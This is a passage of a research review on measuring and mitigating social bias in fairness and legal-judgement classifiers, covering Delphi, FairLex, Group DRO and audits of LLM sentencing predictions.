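The same word patterns also carry stereotypes. Bozdag, Sevim and Koç (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Legal Contextualized Language Models*, tested BERT-type models for legal text with sentence templates containing crime words from an FBI database. Such templates show whether a model links a crime more strongly with men or with women. But they measure associations in the base model, which a classifier built on that model may or may not use when it predicts a verdict.

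### Base model or task data?

The bias transfer hypothesis is that such associations survive fine-tuning and cause harm in the final task. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested it by fine-tuning RoBERTa on two tasks: predicting people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies, and detecting toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Neither task involves judging fairness, but both have well-known biases. For example, the classifier correctly identified surgeons about 1.3 times as often if their biographies had used "he" instead of "she". The researchers had removed the pronouns, so the classifier must have relied on other words, such as "mother".

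The researchers first replaced the pre-trained weights of the base model, RoBERTa, with random ones, which removed all it had learned in pre-training, and then fine-tuned it as before. The pattern of bias across occupations hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two versions. For toxic comments, the correlation was 0.64. A standard method for removing gender associations from the embeddings also had little effect on the biography classifier, however strongly they applied it.

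They then used regression to compare the two sources of bias. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the classifier's success rate on women's biographies, relative to men's, was 6.5% higher. When the base model's link between a pronoun and an occupation was reduced by as much as the standard method reduced it for nurses, this relative success rate changed by only 0.5%. The task data also mattered more than the base model for toxic comments, although the base model had a noticeable effect there.

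But cleaning the task data wasn't enough to remove the bias. Balancing the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation left the pattern of bias almost the same (a correlation of 0.94). The researchers also deleted comments that mentioned identity terms such as "gay" or "Jewish" and retrained the classifiers. The table shows how closely each version's pattern of false positives (comments wrongly flagged as "toxic") matched that of the ordinary pre-trained classifier.

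| | Identity terms present in training comments | Identity terms absent |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 1 (the comparison) | 0.93 |
| Model without pre-training | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The usual pattern of bias disappeared only when both sources were removed. Pre-training exposes a model to online text that uses "gay" as an insult, so the model can flag a harmless comment containing the word even if the word never appears in the task data. A model without pre-training can learn the same bias from a few toxic comments in the task data. This explains why removing either source alone had so little effect, and why the regression result doesn't mean the base model is harmless.

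*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024), a later test, also found that the task data explained most of the bias in the final classifier. It used the same biography task and a similar design, so it is better evidence that the result can be repeated than that the result holds for other tasks.

Two other studies found more transfer. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) trained a model on a labelled task with a method for reducing bias, then fine-tuned it on another task without that method. Steed and colleagues report that this approach can reduce bias in the later task. They consider this compatible with their results, because the approach also relies on fine-tuning to override what the model learned earlier. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases from pre-training can persist even when the task data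 do not contain them. That study used image classifiers, but Steed and colleagues saw a similar result when they removed the identity terms.

Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. A weak link between bias in the base model and bias in the final task could mean that bias does not transfer, or that one of the measures is poor. The thesis *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing* found that the most widely used measure of bias in base models does not predict bias in later tasks. It also found that small differences in metrics have led many studies to irreconcilable results.

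### Bias in prompted models

A prompted model has no task training that could override its earlier associations. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families, all older than today's leading models. Each model had to identify which person a pronoun refers to in 3,160 sentences that mention two occupations. An invented example in the same style is "The nurse called the surgeon because she was late."

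To avoid the measurement problem, the researchers always measured how much more often a model chose an occupation when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". They calculated this first from the words each model was most likely to produce next, then from its answers to multiple-choice prompts. The two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 across 40 occupations. On a separate question-answering test, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

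A high correlation means that the bias kept its pattern, but it may still have shrunk. For the largest Llama model, the average gap between "he" and "she" fell from 22% to 10% when the researchers prompted it without examples. Adding examples to the prompt, including ones that went against stereotypes, could also reduce the gap without removing the pattern. Some correlation is unsurprising because the same model produced both sets of answers. Still, developers cannot assume that a carefully worded prompt removes a model's earlier biases.

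The first place to look for bias in a fairness classifier is the task labels if the model was fine-tuned, or the base model if it was prompted. Deleting words such as "woman" or "Muslim" from the training data is unlikely to be enough in either case.

### Delphi and its training data

Delphi, a model fine-tuned to predict moral judgements, is a large-scale example of this approach. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) described the system and its online demo, which received more than four million queries. The final version of the study, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

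Delphi starts from a version of the 11-billion-parameter language model T5 that other researchers had already trained on questions about everyday common sense. Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned this version on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements. Delphi answers "it's good" to "helping a friend" and "it's bad" to "helping a friend spread fake news".

The collection is less varied than its size suggests. About 1.5 million of the judgements come from Social Chemistry, which has only 292,000 rules, or roughly one for every five judgements. Software created many of the extra examples by rewording the originals. For instance, from the rule that it is kind to protect other people's feelings, it also produced the claim that this is rude, with the answer "no, it is kind". Most of the rules have a label from only one annotator, so one person's opinion can appear several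 times in the training data. If the original label is wrong, all the copies repeat the error and can't average it out.

In the 2025 version, Delphi was 92.8% accurate on items it had not seen before, based on 1,000 answers checked by crowdworkers. GPT-3 scored 60.2% when prompted without examples and 82.8% with them, while GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. All three models are now old. The crowdworkers came from Mechanical Turk, as did many of the original annotators, so the score cannot reveal biases that the two groups share.

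Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy after training on only 0.1% of the data, or about 1,700 examples. It therefore seems to have learned much of what it needed for the test before training on most of the judgements, which is consistent with the "moral direction" found in other pre-trained models. Checking the Norm Bank for errors would therefore not necessarily reveal the source of every bias in Delphi.

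### The human rights test

To measure bias directly, Jiang and colleagues wrote 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and combined each with 213 identities. This gave 8,094 sentences, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has all the rights in the declaration, so they counted any disagreement by the model as an error.

| Version | Statements about the world as it is | Statements with "should" |
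|---|---|---|
| Original Delphi | 1.3% (about 105 errors) | 0.2% (about 16) |
| After repair (Delphi+) | 0.7% (about 57) | 0.1% (about 8) |

Delphi's error rate varied by group. It made no errors for gender or sexual orientation, but its error rate was 6.07% for socioeconomic groups, including poor and homeless people. It also made errors about people from places such as North Korea and the Middle East, and about some privileged groups, including wealthy and beautiful people. Jiang and colleagues suggest that writers rarely mention privilege except to criticise it, so the words for privileged groups may have picked up negative associations.

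Adding "should" to the statements removed about 85% of the errors. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that Delphi had learned people's hopes for a less biased world. Some of the original errors may also have been reasonable answers to a different question. "People from North Korea have the right to freedom of expression" could mean that the declaration promises this right or that the government allows it. A few statements described abuses, such as being held in slavery, and agreeing that this happens to a group doesn't mean approving of it. The 0.2% error rate is therefore a better estimate of how often Delphi denied that a group ought to have a right.

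To repair Delphi, the researchers selected 78,131 queries that people had typed into its demo. About 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 race and 30,000 other identities. At least three annotators checked Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. The researchers then used these corrections and the Norm Bank to train Delphi+, which made about half as many errors as Delphi.

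This is good evidence that new task data can reduce a bias, as Steed and colleagues' results would suggest. It does not show whether the original bias came from the Norm Bank or from pre-training, because adding corrections could counteract bias from either source. The test is also narrow, since a model could correctly label the statement that homeless people have the right to own property and still too readily label it acceptable for a landlord to keep a homeless person's belongings.

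### Critics and auditors

Talat and colleagues object to predicting moral judgements at all, however accurate the predictions. They argue that a model trained to minimise cross-entropy can at best reproduce the answers of the people whose judgements it learned from, at the time they gave them. An average of those answers is useful if the question has a factual answer. In a well-known contest, people guessed the weight of an ox, and the mean of their guesses was very close to the true weight. Moral questions have no such measurement to check the average against. In parts of Europe most people hold prejudiced views about Roma, and a model trained on their judgements would learn those views as correct.

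They also reject the claim that Delphi only describes what people think. A survey can report that 70% of people disapprove of something, but Delphi just answers "it's wrong", which tells the user what to think. They argue that moral views improve through debate and dissent, and that nobody can debate with a model or hold it responsible. They add that many of the training examples are not moral judgements. Drinking soy milk is "bad" if you are allergic to soy, for instance, but only because it might make you ill.

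Fraser and colleagues later gave Delphi questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral values. Its answers put most weight on personal autonomy, care and fairness, and less on loyalty, authority and purity. They were in line with the view that everyone's welfare matters equally, but against harming one person to help others. Fraser and colleagues conclude that these answers resemble the outlook of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, much like the people who labelled the data.

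Fraser and colleagues' other results fit less well with the idea that Delphi's values match its annotators'. People whose morality centres on autonomy and harm tend to tolerate acts that are disgusting but harmless, such as eating a pet dog that a car has killed. Delphi judged the acts in all five stories of this kind wrong, along with 11 of 16 acts that were merely odd, such as putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. Its answers to the questionnaires also depended on wording. On one part, it agreed with every statement, so Fraser and colleagues had to measure its values by whether it rejected milder opposing statements with words like "sometimes" and "rarely". The match with the annotators is plausible, but the questionnaires may partly have measured how Delphi responds to such words.

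Rystrøm (2023), in *Apolitical Intelligence?*, tested whether Delphi was less certain about questions on which Americans disagree. The comparison used answers to questions about social issues from ISideWith, a website that matches people with political parties. For a yes-or-no question, if a share $g_1$ of people answer yes and $g_2$ answer no, the measure of disagreement is

$$\text{contention} = 4g_1g_2$$

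Contention is 1 for an even split and 0 if everyone agrees. If Delphi had learned how divided the public was on each question, its probabilities would have been closer to even when contention was high. Rystrøm found no relationship between contention and Delphi's probabilities, and Delphi was confident about most questions however divided people were.

If the cross-entropy argument holds, Delphi's probabilities should match the division among its annotators, but its confidence was a poor guide to whether people would dispute a verdict. The annotators may have agreed with one another more than the public does, or Delphi may have seen too few similar texts to learn how divided they were.

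Delphi's answers were also about 11 percentage points closer to Democrats' views than to those of all ISideWith users, and 14 points further from Republicans' views. Delphi's confidence alone could explain why it matched a party better than the whole public, since members of a party tend to agree with one another more, but not why that party was the Democrats. ISideWith's users are not a representative sample, but millions of people have answered some of its questions, and the 25-point difference between the parties is large.

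### The reply from Delphi's creators

In the 2025 version, Jiang and colleagues accept several of these points. They write that Delphi mainly reflects educated, white crowdworkers in the United States, has limited awareness of other cultures, and is not ready to guide people's decisions. They publish the Norm Bank as a record of what some people think, without endorsing every judgement in it.

Jiang and colleagues base their defence on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 looking for moral principles in the patterns of many people's judgements. He later added that principles of justice must also correct those judgements, because a whole society can share a prejudice. Jiang and colleagues see Delphi as the first half of this process and agree that it needs the second. They also argue that critics overemphasise moral disagreement, since research in law, anthropology and psychology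 has found important similarities between people's moral systems.

As a first attempt at the second half, they built a system that combines Delphi with ten rules, such as "do not kill", from the philosopher Bernard Gert. The system rewords a query, such as "genocide if it creates jobs", and splits it into parts. It collects Delphi's judgement of each version and part, adds the judgements that follow from the rules, and looks for contradictions. It then keeps the largest consistent set of judgements, counting Delphi's answer to the full query three times as heavily as a rule, and takes a majority vote. The system was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi alone on difficult queries from the demo, but 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank.

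The combined system partly answers Talat and colleagues' objection, because a user can see which rule or judgement led to the verdict and challenge it. However, somebody still has to choose the rules and their weights. The claim that Delphi merely describes people's views is also hard to reconcile with some of its uses. For example, Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to choose the most morally positive sentences for a story-writing model, which made the crowdworkers' average opinion the standard that the stories had to meet.

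### Fairness instructions and training penalties

The easiest remedy for a classifier that has already picked up a bias is to tell it to be fair. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), a study by Google researchers, compared this with changes to training. The study used PaLM 2, now an old model, to detect toxic comments in a collection of more than 400,000 comments. This is moderation data, so the results may not carry over to verdicts about whether a contract or dismissal is fair.

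One classifier was a prompted model that answered yes or no to whether a comment was toxic. The other was a simple statistical model trained to predict the label from PaLM's internal numbers for each comment. Training the second classifier this way is a limited form of fine-tuning, because PaLM itself does not change.

The table shows the false positive rate for comments that mention each group, which is the share of non-toxic comments that the classifier flags as toxic. A ratio of 1 means that this rate is the same as for comments about the corresponding majority group (Christians, in the case of religion).

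| Group mentioned | Prompted model | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 1.89 | 2.24 |
| Jewish | 1.48 | 1.71 |
| Transgender | 1.24 | 1.63 |
| Black | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| Asian | 0.95 | 0.36 |

The prompted model's false positive rates were 89% higher for comments about Muslims and 48% higher for comments about Jews than for comments about Christians. If it wrongly flagged 10% of harmless comments about Christians, it would flag about 19% of those about Muslims. Training on the task widened both gaps. The trained classifier's ratio was further from 1 for ten of the 15 groups in the full results, sometimes because it wrongly flagged a group's comments much less often. Some ratios may be unreliable for groups that few comments mention, but the overall pattern suggests that the task data added biases to those already in the base model.

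The researchers then added one of three instructions to the prompt. The first asked the model to be as fair as possible, the second also mentioned the general topic, such as religion, and the third named the particular group. Each instruction either left the gap large or reduced it by making the classifier less accurate, and false positive rates for Muslims and Jews remained about 40% higher than for Christians. The researchers point out that equal error rates are a property of many decisions taken together, while the model classifies one comment at a time. An instruction to be fair gives it no information about how often it has wrongly flagged other comments about Muslims.

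Sivakumar and colleagues likewise found that no prompt they tested reduced bias consistently across models, tasks and groups. Prompts that neither study tested might do so, and newer models may follow such instructions better.

A penalty during training works on many comments at once. It adds a second term to the loss:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda D$$

Here $D$ measures how differently the model scores harmless comments about the two groups, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the loss penalises that difference. Suppose the cross-entropy is 0.30, $D$ is 0.10 and $\lambda = 1$, so the total loss is 0.40. If a change to the model raised the cross-entropy to 0.33 but cut $D$ to 0.02, the total would fall to 0.35. Training would then favour the fairer model, even though it fits the labels slightly less well. With no penalty, training would favour the original model because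 its cross-entropy is lower.

For the trained classifier, this method gave the best balance between accuracy and equal false positive rates. Developers cannot use it on a model they only prompt, but they can train a small second model to adjust the prompted model's scores. This adjustment also reduced the gap in false positive rates without a severe loss of accuracy, and it still helped when researchers applied it to a larger version of PaLM. On court cases, researchers have also tried giving extra weight in training to the group with the highest loss.

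All of these methods depend on the labels they are supposed to improve on. The penalty compares scores only for comments with the reference label "not toxic", and in this dataset a comment was labeled "toxic" if even one annotator objected to it. If annotators had wrongly objected to many harmless comments about Muslims, the penalty would exclude those comments, and the cross-entropy term would still train the model to flag them.

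## Classifiers trained on court decisions

A court's ruling has a legal authority that a crowdworker's opinion lacks. If a tribunal rules that a dismissal was unfair, it was unfair in law unless a higher court overturns the ruling. Rulings therefore look like better reference labels, but a collection of them also reflects whom the police arrested, who could afford to sue, who settled, who appealed and how past judges tended to decide. A classifier trained on the rulings can learn these patterns along with the law.

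### What the records leave out

Suppose a court wants software to predict which defendants would return for trial if released on bail. Its records show whether the people it released came back, but nobody knows whether the people it detained would have. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, call this problem label indeterminacy. If developers treat every detention as correct, the model learns to copy past detentions, including any prejudice behind them. Leaving out the detained defendants doesn't help much, because judges didn't choose them at random. Settlements cause the same problem. If employers settle most of the claims they expect to lose, a tribunal's records will contain too many weak claims, and nobody knows how the tribunal would have ruled on the settled ones.

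Steging and Zbiegień tested how much appeals matter at the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. A Chamber of seven judges decides most cases, and a few go to the 17-judge Grand Chamber, whose decision is final. The researchers treated Grand Chamber decisions as correct and tried nine ways of handling the Chamber cases, which might have ended differently before the Grand Chamber. These included keeping the Chamber's ruling, as most research does, and dropping the Chamber cases. Several others used the individual judges' votes, for example by recording a violation if even one judge found one. The researchers then fine-tuned Longformer, a language model for long documents, on cases about the right to a fair trial.

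For one case, the average predicted probability of a violation ranged from 0.02 to 0.93, depending on how the training data was labelled. But none of the models predicted well. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the usual labelling method scored 14 on Chamber cases and −5 on Grand Chamber cases. Dropping the Chamber cases raised the Grand Chamber score to 19, but the test included only 34 such cases, and the scores for some methods had a standard deviation of about 20 points between training sets. Unstable training may therefore explain part of the range from 0.02 to 0.93. The experiment is a good reason not to treat rulings as fixed facts, but it can't show which labelling method is best.

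### Predicting a court and judging a case

A model that predicted a court's decisions perfectly would also repeat the court's mistakes. Suppose a tribunal wrongly rejects a fifth of the valid claims from workers who have no lawyer. A model that matched every decision would score 100%, and a model that upheld those claims would score lower. The first model would be more useful to a worker deciding whether to sue, who needs to know what the tribunal will probably do, but a judge who wanted a second opinion on a claim would be better off with the model that upheld the valid claims.

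Researchers also cannot easily tell whether these models predict at all. They rarely have the documents that existed before a ruling, so they use facts from the published judgment, which a judge wrote after deciding the case. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. Each model read a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, then predicted whether the claimant would win, lose or get some other result. The instructions for the summaries prohibited stating the outcome, but phrases such as "claimant failed to" still revealed it. Legal experts found such clues in about a quarter of the test claims.

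The best model, a simple classifier that counted three-word phrases, had a macro-F1 of 62.3%, compared with about 51% for law PhD students who read the same summaries. DeepSeek, a prompted model, scored 47% without examples and 54% with five. Watson and colleagues then trained a classifier on only the 200 phrases that seemed to reveal the outcome, and it scored 56.1%, still ahead of the students. When they removed those phrases and retrained the original model, its score fell only to 61.6%.

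Watson and colleagues conclude that models use such clues when they can but can manage without them. The first claim is well supported, but the second depends on the list of 200 phrases, which DeepSeek selected. On a sample of 30 phrases, its choices matched a law professor's only 53% of the time, so the summaries probably still contained other clues. The list also includes "unauthorised deduction from", which is part of the ordinary name for a claim about unpaid wages, so a claimant could use it before any ruling. Training on documents from before the judgment is a better test. Watson and colleagues report that Medvedeva and colleagues did this for the European Court in 2021 and that performance dropped. However, such documents may also lack facts that a judge later relied on.

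Judging a case well also requires good reasons. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) examined a language model's reasoning on European Court cases. The model gave vague conclusions where the court had been firm, and it relied too heavily on the findings of national courts, some of which higher courts had overturned. Its analysis of whether a restriction was proportionate was shallow. It also leaned towards finding a violation, the most common outcome in the data. This tendency helps a model match the court's past rulings, but the frequency of past violations is not a reason to find one in a new case.

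### FairLex

Chalkidis and colleagues built FairLex to test whether classifiers trained on court records work equally well for different groups. It covers four jurisdictions and five languages.

| Court records | Cases | What the model predicts | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | 11,000 | Which articles of the convention the state violated, if any | Defendant state; applicant's gender and age |
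| US Supreme Court | 9,262 | The topic of the case, from 14 options | Type of respondent; liberal or conservative decision |
| Federal Supreme Court of Switzerland | Over 85,000 | Whether the court grants the request, at least in part | Language; area of law; region |
| Chinese criminal courts | About 100,000 | The length of the prison term, in six bands | Defendant's gender; court's region |

The US dataset labels cases by topic, so only the other three datasets test whether a model can predict a ruling. For all four, Chalkidis and colleagues trained models on older cases and tested them on newer ones, as a real user would have to.

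Court documents are often 3,000 to 6,000 words long, but an ordinary BERT model can process only 512 word pieces at once. The researchers therefore used a hierarchical model. A small BERT-type model processes each paragraph separately and turns it into a list of numbers. A second transformer adjusts each list based on the others. The model then takes the highest value at each position across all the paragraphs to form a single list for the document, and a final layer predicts the label from this list.

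The next table shows the groups with the highest and lowest macro-F1 for each attribute after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Attribute | Highest score | Lowest score | Lowest group's share of training cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court: defendant state | Central and Eastern Europe, 70.2% | Rest of Europe, 48.7% | 20% |
| European Court: gender | Women, 60.6% | Men, 54.4% | 77% |
| European Court: age | 36 to 65, 59.7% | 35 or under, 46.2% | 14% |
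| US: respondent | Organisations, 81.1% | Individuals, 74.9% | 34% |
| US: direction of decision | Conservative, 80.8% | Liberal, 76.2% | 52% |
| Switzerland: language | French, 70.6% | Italian, 65.2% | 5% |
| Switzerland: area of law | Penal, 83.4% | Public, 56.9% | 31% |
| Switzerland: region | Eastern Switzerland, 73.6% | Federation, 63.9% | 3% |
| China: gender | Men, 60.3% | Women, 60.1% | 8% |
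| China: region | Beijing, 66.8% | Sichuan, 56.4% | 14% |

Chalkidis and colleagues write that the gender gap at the European Court is 16.2 points, but their table shows 6.2 points, with higher scores for women's cases. For defendant states, a separate table of results implies scores of 61.5% and 44.9%, a gap of 16.6 points rather than the published 21.5, though the gap is large either way.

### Why some groups get worse predictions

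A shortage of training cases does not fully explain why a model does worse on some groups. Chalkidis and colleagues found that the smallest group had the lowest score for only four of the ten attributes. The count would be five if it included Chinese women, whose score was 0.2 points below men's. Swiss public law has more training cases than any other area of Swiss law but the lowest score, 26.5 points below penal law. An earlier study of the Swiss data suggested that penal rulings are more uniform and therefore easier to predict. If that is right, collecting more public law cases would not close the gap.

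The gap between European states has several possible causes. Cases against states outside Central and Eastern Europe make up only a fifth of the training data, and their mix of outcomes changed more between the training and test periods. The outcome that the model predicts worst also accounts for 57% of their test cases, compared with 7% for Central and Eastern Europe. The low score may therefore have more to do with the kinds of complaint people bring against these states than with the states themselves.

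Chalkidis and colleagues also checked whether one gap in scores could explain another. At the European Court, scores were higher on women's cases than on men's in both groups of states, so the defendant state doesn't explain the gender gap. In Switzerland, scores on Italian-language cases were 13 points below those on French ones in penal law but only about one point below in public law. A team trying to improve the model for Italian speakers could start with the penal cases.

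The gender results leave out many applicants. Software identified gender from words such as "he" and "Mrs", but could not determine it for 37% of the European Court training cases. *HALF* (2025), which reused the data to test prompted models, used OpenAI's o4-mini to infer the missing genders from the judgments. This reduced the unknown share from 38.6% to 15.1%.

A more powerful model can have a larger gap between groups. For defendant states, a simple classifier based on word counts averaged 46.8% across the two groups, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. The transformer averaged 53.2%, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points. With two groups, the standard deviation is half the gap, so these figures imply that the better-served group's score rose from 49.8% to 61.5%, while the other group's rose only from 43.8% to 44.9%. For the other nine attributes, the transformer had both a higher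 average and a smaller standard deviation.

### Group-robust training

Ordinary fine-tuning can neglect small groups, and group-robust training changes the loss to prevent this. The best-known method, Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), gives each group $g$ a weight $w_g$ and increases the weight of groups with a high loss $L_g$:

$$\text{total loss} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} w_g L_g \qquad w_g^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_g e^{L_g}}{\sum_{h=1}^{G} w_h e^{L_h}}$$

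Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.4 and 0.8. After one update, the weights are 0.40 and 0.60. If the losses stayed the same, the group with the higher loss would have 88% of the weight after five updates, and the model could lower its total loss mainly by doing better on that group.

Chalkidis and colleagues also tested three alternatives. V-REx adds a penalty for differences between the groups' losses. Invariant risk minimisation trains the model to use features of the text from which the same final layer works well for every group. Adversarial removal trains another classifier to predict the group from the main model's internal representation, and penalises the main model when the prediction is correct. All four methods also draw equal numbers of cases from each group.

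The table shows the average macro-F1, the spread and the lowest group's score for four of the ten attributes.

| Attribute | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| European Court: defendant state | 53.2 / 8.3 / 44.9 | 55.0 / 5.2 / 49.8 |
| Switzerland: language | 67.8 / 2.1 / 65.0 | 70.5 / 0.6 / 69.9 |
| European Court: age | 54.1 / 5.9 / 46.2 | 52.6 / 6.2 / 44.3 |
| Switzerland: area of law | 69.4 / 9.6 / 56.9 | 57.5 / 5.6 / 52.6 |

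Group DRO raised the lowest group's score for four of the ten attributes and reduced it for six. It worked well for defendant states and Swiss languages, but for Swiss areas of law, the spread shrank only because the areas with high scores lost the most. Adversarial removal had an even more misleading result on US cases. It halved the spread between liberal and conservative decisions, from 1.6 to 0.8 points, which made it the fairest model by spread alone, but the average score fell from 78.1% to 41.0%.

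Chalkidis and colleagues note that these methods have worked in controlled experiments. They think the methods failed here because the groups and labels were unevenly distributed and their proportions changed over time. The Swiss results suggest another reason. Extra weight can help a group that had too little influence on training, as may have happened with Italian-language cases. Public law already had the most training cases, and extra weight does not make rulings in a hard area more predictable.

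Balanced sampling may account for much of the improvement where Group DRO did help. Drawing equal numbers of cases from each group, with no other change, raised the lowest score for defendant states from 44.9% to 48.9%, compared with 49.8% for Group DRO.

Later work on European cases has had similar results. Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, fine-tuned RoBERTa with five methods, including Group DRO, and found that the methods did not always make models fairer. They also ran an extreme test on short biographies, using training data in which every nurse was a woman and every surgeon was a man. Almost all the methods then scored zero on male nurses, and rebalancing could not help because the training data contained none. The only method that worked reliably was replacing names and gendered words with neutral ones.

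El Kacemi and colleagues tried to change the associations inside LegalBERT, a BERT model for legal text. They drew on the Stereotype Content Model (the "SCM" in their title), a psychological theory that people judge social groups by their warmth and competence. During fine-tuning, they applied a penalty that pushed apart the model's representations of opposite words connected with these traits. The average gap in verdict rates went from 0.149 to 0.156 for gender and from 0.119 to 0.117 for ethnicity, changes no larger than the variation between training runs. Pairing the words at random had much the same effect.

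This is reasonable evidence against the method, but the study shows little about women or about rulings. For gender, it compared 931 documents that contained at least one of 40 gender-related words with 69 that contained none. Its labels were the violations applicants alleged, whether or not the court agreed.

Tripathi, Donakanti and colleagues (2024), in *InSaAF*, report a more positive result, though again not with rulings. They fine-tuned three small LLaMA models to decide whether a section of India's criminal code applied to a described act. Their score combines accuracy (F1) with the share of situations in which the model gave the same answer for every identity:

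$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \times \text{consistency} \times \text{F1}}{\text{consistency} + \text{F1}}$$

The combined score rose during fine-tuning for all three models, but it can rise without any gain in fairness. LLaMA-2 began by answering "no" to almost everything, which made it very consistent but useless, so its score must have risen mainly because its accuracy improved.

### Religion in Indian bail cases

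Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?*, tested whether religion affected the predictions of a model trained on bail rulings. They used 10,000 Hindi-language cases from courts in Uttar Pradesh, and judges had granted bail in 36% of them. The model was not a language model but a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions. Its only inputs were five keywords from the text of each case and two categories of crime. In some cases, one of the keywords was a Hindu or Muslim name.

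Girhepuje and colleagues swapped these names and measured how much the tree's predicted probability of refusing bail changed. The average change was 0.237, enough to move a 50% probability to about 74% or 26%. The change was 0.48 for theft and 0.38 for dowry cases, but only 0.07 for murder and 0.05 for drugs. They call this a measure of demographic parity, but swapping names in the same case is closer to a counterfactual test.

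It is much less clear which group the tree favoured. In 11 murder cases where the tree had refused bail, Hindu replacement names changed the prediction to "granted" 69 times in total and Muslim names 53 times, which the researchers interpret as a bias in favour of Hindus. In three dowry cases where the tree had granted bail, Hindu names changed the prediction to "refused" 22 times and Muslim names 13 times, which they interpret as a bias against Hindus. Hindu names caused more changes in both directions, and trying more Hindu names than Muslim ones would produce the same pattern.

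A name also has an unusually large influence when it is one of only seven features, and a language model that read the whole case might respond to it less. Girhepuje and colleagues warn that their results do not show bias in the Indian courts. They suggest the tree may have learned a skewed pattern because Hindus are the majority in Uttar Pradesh and probably appear in more of the cases.

### Auditing prompted models

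A model can learn the habits of courts from judgments and news reports in its general training data, even without fine-tuning on rulings. *LLMs on Trial*, the largest audit of this problem described here, took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and altered 65 factors that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's gender, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial. This produced 177,100 versions of the facts. Legal experts excluded cases where a factor might be legally relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. Sixteen prompted models then predicted prison sentences.

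The audit measures three things. Inconsistency is how often a prediction changes when a factor changes. Bias means that the changes tend to go in one direction. Imbalanced inaccuracy means that predictions are further from the real sentence for one group than for another. Suppose the real sentence is 24 months, and a model predicts 20 months for a man and 28 for a woman. The model is biased, but its inaccuracy is balanced because both predictions are off by four months.

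To measure bias, the researchers compared different versions of the same case:

$$\ln(\text{sentence}+1) = \text{level for this case} + \alpha \times \text{changed factor} + \text{error}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.05 for a factor, changing it makes the predicted sentence about 5% longer. The audit made 96 comparisons of this kind for each model, so some would look significant by luck. If each has a probability $\tau$ of doing so, the probability of getting at least $k$ significant results by chance is

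$$p = \sum_{l=k}^{96}\binom{96}{l}\tau^{l}(1-\tau)^{96-l}$$

Chance would produce only about ten significant biases per model, even at $\tau = 0.1$, the looser of the two thresholds. Of the 15 models tested at their least random setting, 14 had significantly more biases than chance would explain. The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, which is doubtful when one model judges many of the same cases, but some models had about 30 significant biases, far more than the ten expected by chance.

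On average, changing a factor altered the predicted sentence in more than 15% of cases. Some of this may be random, because models can give different answers to identical prompts. Biases were more common for personal characteristics than for other factors, and often matched patterns that researchers have found in real courts. When gender had a significant effect, the models generally predicted shorter sentences for women, and when household registration did, they tended to predict longer sentences for people registered in rural areas.

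More accurate models had a larger number of statistically significant biases. The researchers suggest that a model gets better at predicting sentence lengths by learning the courts' habits, including the unfair ones. But they found fewer significant biases in less consistent models, probably because random variation hides small effects. If the more accurate models were also more consistent, their biases would be easier to detect without being larger. None of the models was accurate enough to be useful. The average error was about 65 months, or 219% of the real sentence. A prediction that is too short can't be wrong by more than 100%, so many predictions must have been far too long.

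The audit found no significant effect of a model's size or release date on bias or imbalanced inaccuracy, though larger models may have been less consistent. Developers therefore can't assume that switching to a newer or larger model will remove the problem. Still, a comparison of 16 models could easily miss a moderate improvement. Most of the models were also small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

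The same group turned the audit into a free toolkit, described in *JustEva* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). A developer connects a model, and the software sends it the altered cases, runs the statistics and displays the three measures. Users don't need to program, and they can add their own factors. In a trial with three prompted models, all now old, GLM 4 had 27 significant biases, while Qwen2.5 72B and Gemini Flash 1.5 had 30 each. A developer outside China would need new cases, since both the facts and the list of irrelevant factors come from Chinese law.

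In *Bias or Justice?*, Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025) ran a smaller test using one imaginary crime. They gave three prompted models a Polish indictment for stealing a smartphone from a shop and changed only the defendant's personal details. Mixtral's sentences for men ranged from zero to 40 months for the same crime. This variation is a more serious problem than the differences between groups, which were mostly small. Only one of six comparisons between men and women was significant. Llama 3.3 gave men longer suspended sentences, 23.4 months compared with 20.9 for women. With six tests, there is about a 26% chance of getting at least one significant result by luck.

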